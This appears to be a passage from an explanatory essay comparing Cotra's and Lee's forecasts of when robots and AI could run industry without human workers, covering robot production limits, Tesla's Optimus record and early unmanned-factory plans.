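Lee's forecast has two stages. First, somebody has to build a robot with all the physical abilities of a person. Lee then allows 10 to 20 years to get from that prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. His median of 50 years therefore implies that the prototype is roughly 30 to 40 years away. Yet he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. His forecast is long mostly because he expects robot bodies to remain inadequate for decades after AI can do the thinking.

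Lee compares robots with aircraft to explain why robots might take several decades to match human hands. Planes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Similarly, a hand that heals after a cut may need a different technology from steel and plastic. However, airlines never needed artificial birds, and Lee accepts that reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the machines around them. An AI that could do all human thinking could also help design better robots, which makes a delay of several decades harder to believe.

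Cotra thinks that robots' minds limit them more than their bodies do. Tesla's experience with its humanoid robot, Optimus, suggests that both are problems. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that the robots' hands are fragile and that Tesla has to program the robots for specific tasks.

The size of a robot fleet depends on how fast factories make robots and how long the robots last. If factories make 500,000 robots a year and each lasts five years, 2.5 million will be working at any time. If each lasts a month, only about 42,000 will be. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk listed making sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month among the problems Tesla still has to solve.

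Lee often asks whether a robot would be economically viable, which is a stricter test than self-sufficiency. If people were gone, AI systems could keep using robots that had cost more than human workers. But companies have to install the robots while they can still hire people, and few will buy machines that lose money. Cost therefore affects when the milestone arrives, even though it isn't part of the definition.

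Cotra asked whether forecasters should extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably as output grows, but he doesn't think reliability improves predictably. He says the self-driving car company Waymo had software that handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

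Cotra's date is also earlier than Lee's because she thinks a few thousand people could do the scattered work that millions of robots would leave undone, while Lee expects it to take tens of millions of people.

Cotra's forecast also includes a route that Lee's objections to humanoids don't address. Very capable AI might direct laboratory research that produces microscopic, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee thinks this might take decades even with smart AI. There is little evidence either way, and the robot figures below are less useful to anyone who gives this route much weight.

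### How fast could factories make robots?

The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start from output in 2025:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
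| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Annual output would have to double 12.6 times to reach 100 million humanoids, the low end of Lee's range. That would take a little over six years at the recent pace, or nearly 13 if output doubled once a year. But the recent pace is a poor guide, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière trust the growth figure for four-legged robots more, because companies use those for inspection and security.

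Sudden demand has sped up production of other complicated goods. During the Second World War, American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Governments at war can order car factories to make tanks, and they would not automatically do the same for robots. But a robot that could replace most manual workers would also be exceptionally profitable.

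Increasing output requires new factories, which take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in the United States can take as little as six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory floor and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. Denain and Rivière derive the floor space from a plant where the American company Agility currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year and hopes to make 10,000. They assume it will reach 60% of that target. Their estimate assumes about as many robots per square foot as car plants produce vehicles, so it is reasonable for a mature industry but probably too optimistic for a new one.

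Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful. Manufacturers make seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a compact set of gears between a motor and a joint. A small electric motor spins fast with little turning force, or torque, but a knee or an elbow has to move slowly with a lot of it, so the reducer trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor that spins 3,000 times a minute with 0.5 newton-metres of torque turns the joint 30 times a minute with 50 newton-metres, minus friction. The gears also have to fit very closely, because a tenth of a degree of play in the shoulder lets a hand 60 cm away move by about a millimetre.

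Denain and Rivière divide the world's output of each kind of reducer by the number in a fairly simple humanoid:

| Reducer | Made per year | Per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry heavy loads | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, common in elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for tight spaces such as wrists | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

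Current supply therefore caps production at about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the output of 2025. The true limit is lower because other machines, including industrial robot arms, also need reducers. Dexterous hands could lower it further. If each robot needed 44 more reducers for its fingers, all strain wave gears, its total would triple, and the supply of those gears would be enough for only about 210,000 robots a year.

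This cap should rise. Reducers need accuracy to within micrometres, but not the clean rooms or nanometre precision that chips require. Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière consider a quadrupling by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold.

They then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027. They consider producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The estimate assumes that people run everything and leaves out robots that build robots, so it describes growth before self-replication starts to matter.

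If Cotra is right that millions of robots would be enough, robot production alone would not rule out her ten-year forecast. If the system needs 100 million or more, ten years would be tight even after a surge in demand. Either way, someone must first make a robot useful enough to cause that surge.

### What Tesla promised and what it built

Tesla has announced the largest production plans for humanoids, and its record shows how far such plans can slip.

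| When Tesla or Musk set the target | Target | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the end of 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 | Probably missed |
| October 2025 | A production line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Line mostly installed by October 2026, but far from full speed |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | Large-scale production around the last quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

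The judgment on the first target comes from The Verge's *Tesla says production-ready Optimus robot is coming soon*, and the second target comes from Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). In October 2025, the production line for a million robots a year was expected in a little over a year. A year later, Lambert reports, Musk said it would take at least another year to reach a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. The newest target comes from EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

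Output has nevertheless grown quickly. Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August, according to Lambert, who summarises a report by The Information. The world made about 300 humanoids a week in 2025, so Tesla alone had probably matched that by August. Managers want a line capable of making more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026. If Tesla made 400 a week in August, it would have to double output about every three months to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027.

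Tesla keeps most of its robots for testing, training and collecting data, so these numbers don't show that companies have found uses for them. Some work in its factories, in closely supervised areas, and Tesla doesn't plan to sell the current version. People still do much of the work of making the robots. When Tesla stopped building two of its car models in May, it moved their workers and engineers to the robot programme. Using robots to build robots is therefore still a plan at Tesla, and mostly still a plan at UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou.

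The limits Epoch AI found also apply to the larger plans. A line making a million robots a year would need twice as many reducers as the world currently supplies. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) describes a second factory under construction in Texas, with a planned long-term capacity of 10 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that this output would fill about 20 plants the size of Tesla's existing one in Texas. Tesla would have to use its floor space far more efficiently than carmakers do, or build many more factories.

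### What forecasters expected in the 1970s

In September 1979 Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, told an audience in San Francisco that the technology for a self-replicating machine already existed and that "the necessary development could be accomplished in a decade or so". In the speech, which Freitas and Merkle quote, he suggested that a 100-ton lunar seed could make 20 billion pounds of aluminium a year after 20 years of copying. Some NASA officials were embarrassed and said privately that the agency had no detailed plan for such robots.

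The summer study that Frosch supported gave NASA a plan in 1980, but he left when the administration changed. His successors did not fund the plan, so nobody tested whether a decade of serious work would have been enough. It almost certainly would not have been, because the team had no full parts list and no design for a chip plant, and no robot of the time could have repaired an unfamiliar fault.

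Frosch noted that mathematicians had proved self-replication possible more than 15 years earlier, and wrongly concluded that engineers were very close to knowing how to do it. Von Neumann's proof assumed the parts already existed, so it was no evidence of how long it would take to learn to make them from soil. Freitas and Zachary were more cautious in 1981 and allowed two decades of dedicated research. That also proved too short, though again nobody did the research.

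Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry funded part of its plan. From 1973 to 1976, it studied a metalworking factory that would make about 2,000 different parts with 10 people instead of 750. It then backed a seven-year national programme with a budget of 12 billion yen, about $57 million at the time.

The designers of the Japanese factory had to remove nine-tenths of the work that a leading system of the period still needed people for, though their goal must have looked like a modest step. Freitas and Zachary describe that earlier system, an automated machining system at the American company Ingersoll-Rand, in which four people per shift produced what would otherwise have taken about 30 operators. It therefore needed 13% of the usual labour, whereas the Japanese factory would have needed 1.3%.

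For a while, attempts to run factories without people seemed to be succeeding. Time's *Brave new world at the factory* describes a new plant in Nagoya where machines milled eight-ton castings in the dark at midnight, with a night watchman as the only worker. The Press' *Japan builds factory with no workers* (1981) reports that by November 1981 the owner, Yamazaki, was planning to export unmanned factories to the West. Some of his American customers worried that trade unions would object.

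Faults turned out to be a bigger obstacle than the unions. Almost 30 years later, Yamafuji (2009) wrote in *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots* that even if a factory could automate all its direct production work, it still needed people to restore the line when something went wrong. The planners had been roughly right about cutting metal, where FANUC's machines eventually ran for weeks without staff. But they underestimated faults, and they could learn little from a metalworking shop about assembly, wiring or the industries that supplied the shop.

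A later plan failed more completely. Freitas and Merkle cite a 1990s Japanese proposal for robots to build an entire lunar station by 2024, but no such station exists.

This record gives reason to distrust short timelines extrapolated from a proof, a prototype or one well-chosen factory. It is weaker evidence against Cotra, who expects machines to have a general ability to learn physical tasks. None of the earlier machines had this ability. The record also doesn't support any particular long timeline, because no government or company made the sustained attempt that would have shown how long the work takes.

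### What would move a forecast?

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. The table combines their suggestions with measures that follow from the limits on production:

| Sign | Points to an earlier date | Points to a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid output | Keeps doubling every year beyond a few hundred thousand, with repeat orders from factories | Levels off once laboratories and showrooms have enough |
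| Durability | Robots work for years, and other robots repair them | Motors and fingers still wear out within months |
| Hands | Performance improves steadily as prices fall | Even a hand that cost $100 million would fall far short of a human one |
| General skill | The same robot learns new jobs and handles unfamiliar faults | Engineers still have to program each job |
| Reducers | Supply grows tenfold within a few years | Supply only doubles or quadruples by 2030 |
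| People behind AI | Fewer people produce more chips and power, including at suppliers | Staff disappear from final plants but not from suppliers |

The market research firm TrendForce predicted in November 2026 that more than two million humanoids would be sold in 2030, according to *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시* (박, 2026). This forecast can be checked against the first row, and it falls within the range Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a surge in demand. Lee's forecast will look too slow if sales reach that level mainly because factories want the robots, while Cotra's will look too fast, at least for the humanoid route, if sales stay in the tens of thousands.

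Videos of robots deserve much less weight. In early December, Tesla's British branch posted one in which an Optimus hand fits parts into a watch and picks up a raspberry without crushing it. 박 says it is apparently a concept video, and even a genuine recording would not show how often the hand fails or how long it lasts. A log of working hours between repairs would be far more informative. Musk has said that many humanoid demonstrations run scripted routines that wouldn't work in the real world. Two days before the video appeared, he told shareholders that "the robot does not have self-repair".

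Cotra and Lee would draw different conclusions if robots improved quickly but most were specialised machines bolted to factory floors, and companies bought few humanoids. Lee would take this as a sign that people will keep an essential role, carrying parts between machines and repairing them. Cotra would still count it as progress if the specialised machines took over more of the work, though she accepts that the last tasks might need humanoids or something more exotic.

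To settle this, she wants someone to map the whole chain behind AI, from mines to data centres, and count how many people each stage still needs. Researchers could then repeat the count every year. A falling total would be good evidence of progress towards self-sufficiency, but they would also have to check which jobs remained. Ten people whose work nobody knows how to automate are a much bigger obstacle than a thousand whom robots could replace next year.
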